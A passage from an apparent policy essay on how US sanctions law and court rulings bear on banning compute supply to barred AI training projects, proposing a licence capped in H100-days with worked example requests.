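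President Trump tested this limit in August 2020, when he used IEEPA to order bans on dealings with the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. The Commerce Department's rules would have barred American companies from distributing the apps or hosting their data. Hosting is a form of supplying compute, so the resulting lawsuits are the best guide to how the exemption might apply.

A California judge blocked the WeChat ban under the First Amendment, accepting that the app was a "public square" for Chinese Americans. Carl Nichols, a judge in Washington, D.C., blocked part of the TikTok ban because the content users exchanged fell under the exemption for informational material, according to Just Security's *Biden Paused Trump's WeChat and TikTok Bans*. The exemption does not cover acts that violate the espionage laws, but Nichols observed that TikTok users share memes rather than national defense information,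 according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2020).

The government's best argument for restricting companies' dealings was that it had regulated business-to-business transactions, not personal communications or information (DOJ's *Memorandum in Opposition to TikTok*). In a separate suit by people who made TikTok videos, a Pennsylvania judge rejected a similar argument because the government had ignored the word "indirectly" (ASIL Insights, 2021). The judge found that the ban's effect on information was "in no way tangential" (Hogan Lovells, *Court rulings reinforce limitations on sweeping executive orders based on IEEPA*). President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had decided the question.

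These rulings would help a cloud company that hosted a barred project's public chatbot or website. They would help much less with training, because a training run does not carry messages between people. OFAC's regulations also limit the exemption to materials that already exist and exclude services for creating new ones. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the Third Circuit accepted that limit and upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had offered Iranian companies software and advice tailored to their needs. Renting out chips to train a new model looks like one of the excluded services.

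The case for exempting a finished model under IEEPA is stronger. Congress exempted information in any format, and a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a file that a developer can publish for anyone to download. The government could reply that weights are more like a machine than a book, since people use them to do work. It might also rely on a clause that removes the exemption for some materials under export control. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS abolished its export classification for model weights in November 2026, which weakened that argument. No court appears to have decided the question.

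The exemption limits only the president's powers under IEEPA. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a separate statute that barred American companies from hosting or distributing TikTok while a Chinese company controlled it. Congress could similarly ban the supply of compute without including the exemption. The ban could still explicitly protect papers, finished models and public websites, which would keep it focused on training.

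### What if officials list a developer by mistake?

A license for lawful users does not help a developer that officials have wrongly put on the list of barred projects. In January 2021, the Defense Department listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. A federal judge blocked the listing in March because the evidence was weak, and the department dropped it in May. Xiaomi had the money to wait and sue, but a startup that lost its cloud account for four months might close.

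Getting off the existing lists can be slow. A foreign terrorist organization that misses the 30-day deadline to challenge its listing in court can ask the secretary of state to revoke it, but only after two years. OFAC accepts requests at any time but has no fixed deadline for deciding them. The UN's model for its ISIS and al-Qaeda list is better because an independent ombudsperson reviews requests. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects the recommendation or a member refers the case to the Security Council.

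Even 60 days is a long time for a developer to go without computers. A compute law could let a listed developer keep email, payroll and a small amount of AI computing during its appeal, and require suppliers to preserve its data. A developer listed by mistake could then resume work after its appeal, while one listed correctly would have gained little, provided its allowance was far below the size of a forbidden training run.

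### A draft general license for compute

The draft offenses would not prohibit supplying compute to an ordinary university or hospital. The license would specify which checks are enough, so that suppliers do not refuse such customers out of fear.

BIS has tried a license exception based on size. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send each recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, which could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 32 days. The exception's cap was too high to stop a forbidden training run, and it didn't account for how long people used the chips.

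A better measure is the H100-day, the work one H100 can do in a day. At the rate used throughout the invented example, 10²⁴ operations take about 54,000 H100-days. The license could allow a tenth of that:

> A supplier may provide AI computing to an accredited university, a licensed hospital or a registered safety-testing organization if the user and its affiliates receive no more than 5,400 H100-days, or the equivalent in other chips, from all suppliers in any 12 months. For any other user whose identity the supplier has verified, the limit is 540 H100-days. The user must state in writing that it will not resell the computing, work for a listed project, or help train any model past the legal limit, counting earlier training of that model. The supplier must confirm the order through contact details in an official register, report it to the national compute office, and keep identity, billing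 and chip-use records for five years. A supplier that meets these conditions commits no offense and owes no penalty, unless it knew that the user or the stated purpose was false, or if it ignored a specific warning. The size limits expire after one year unless officials renew or change them. If officials do nothing, the old limits continue for 90 days.

Only the size limits expire, because better algorithms could make even a small allowance of compute dangerous. The list of covered users stays in force, so a hospital keeps its place even if officials miss a deadline. The national office adds up orders placed with different suppliers, which no single company can do.

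Larger orders would remain legal, but the supplier would need a specific license to get the same protection. Officials could have ten working days to decide. They could attach conditions to the license that BIS set for some chip exports in January 2026, such as checks to prevent unauthorized remote access and a list of remote users in certain countries.

The table applies the license to six requests. The compute estimate for the first uses a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a word or part of a word). Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would therefore take about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

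| Request | H100-days | Does the license cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A university trains the 7-billion-parameter model | About 4,500 | Yes |
| A hospital runs a scan-reading model on 10 H100s all year | 3,650 | Yes |
| Safety testers retrain a large public model on 500 H100s for 60 days | 30,000 | No, they need a specific license |
| Safety testers check a barred project's model at its request | 200 | No, this is work for a listed project |
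| A barred project posing as a hospital orders 2,000 H100s for 104 days | 208,000 | No, the order is too large |
| The same project orders 50 H100s for 100 days | 5,000 | No, but forged papers might deceive the supplier |

Safety testing is the hardest use to fit under the license. Testers may need large amounts of compute to find out what a powerful model can do, and the models most worth testing may belong to barred projects. If such a project paid for a test, the test could also help it improve the model or free its own chips for training. Officials could instead commission the test and receive the results first.

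In the last row, the project would get less than a tenth of the compute it needs to reach the treaty limit. It would need at least ten fake hospitals or universities, or a hundred fake startups, and would have to make chips in many separate accounts work together. Confirming orders through an official register would expose most fake institutions, but not a professor who let the project use a real university's account. As with BIS's exception for recommender systems, the supplier would have to take the user's word about the work, so the size limit is the more reliable protection.
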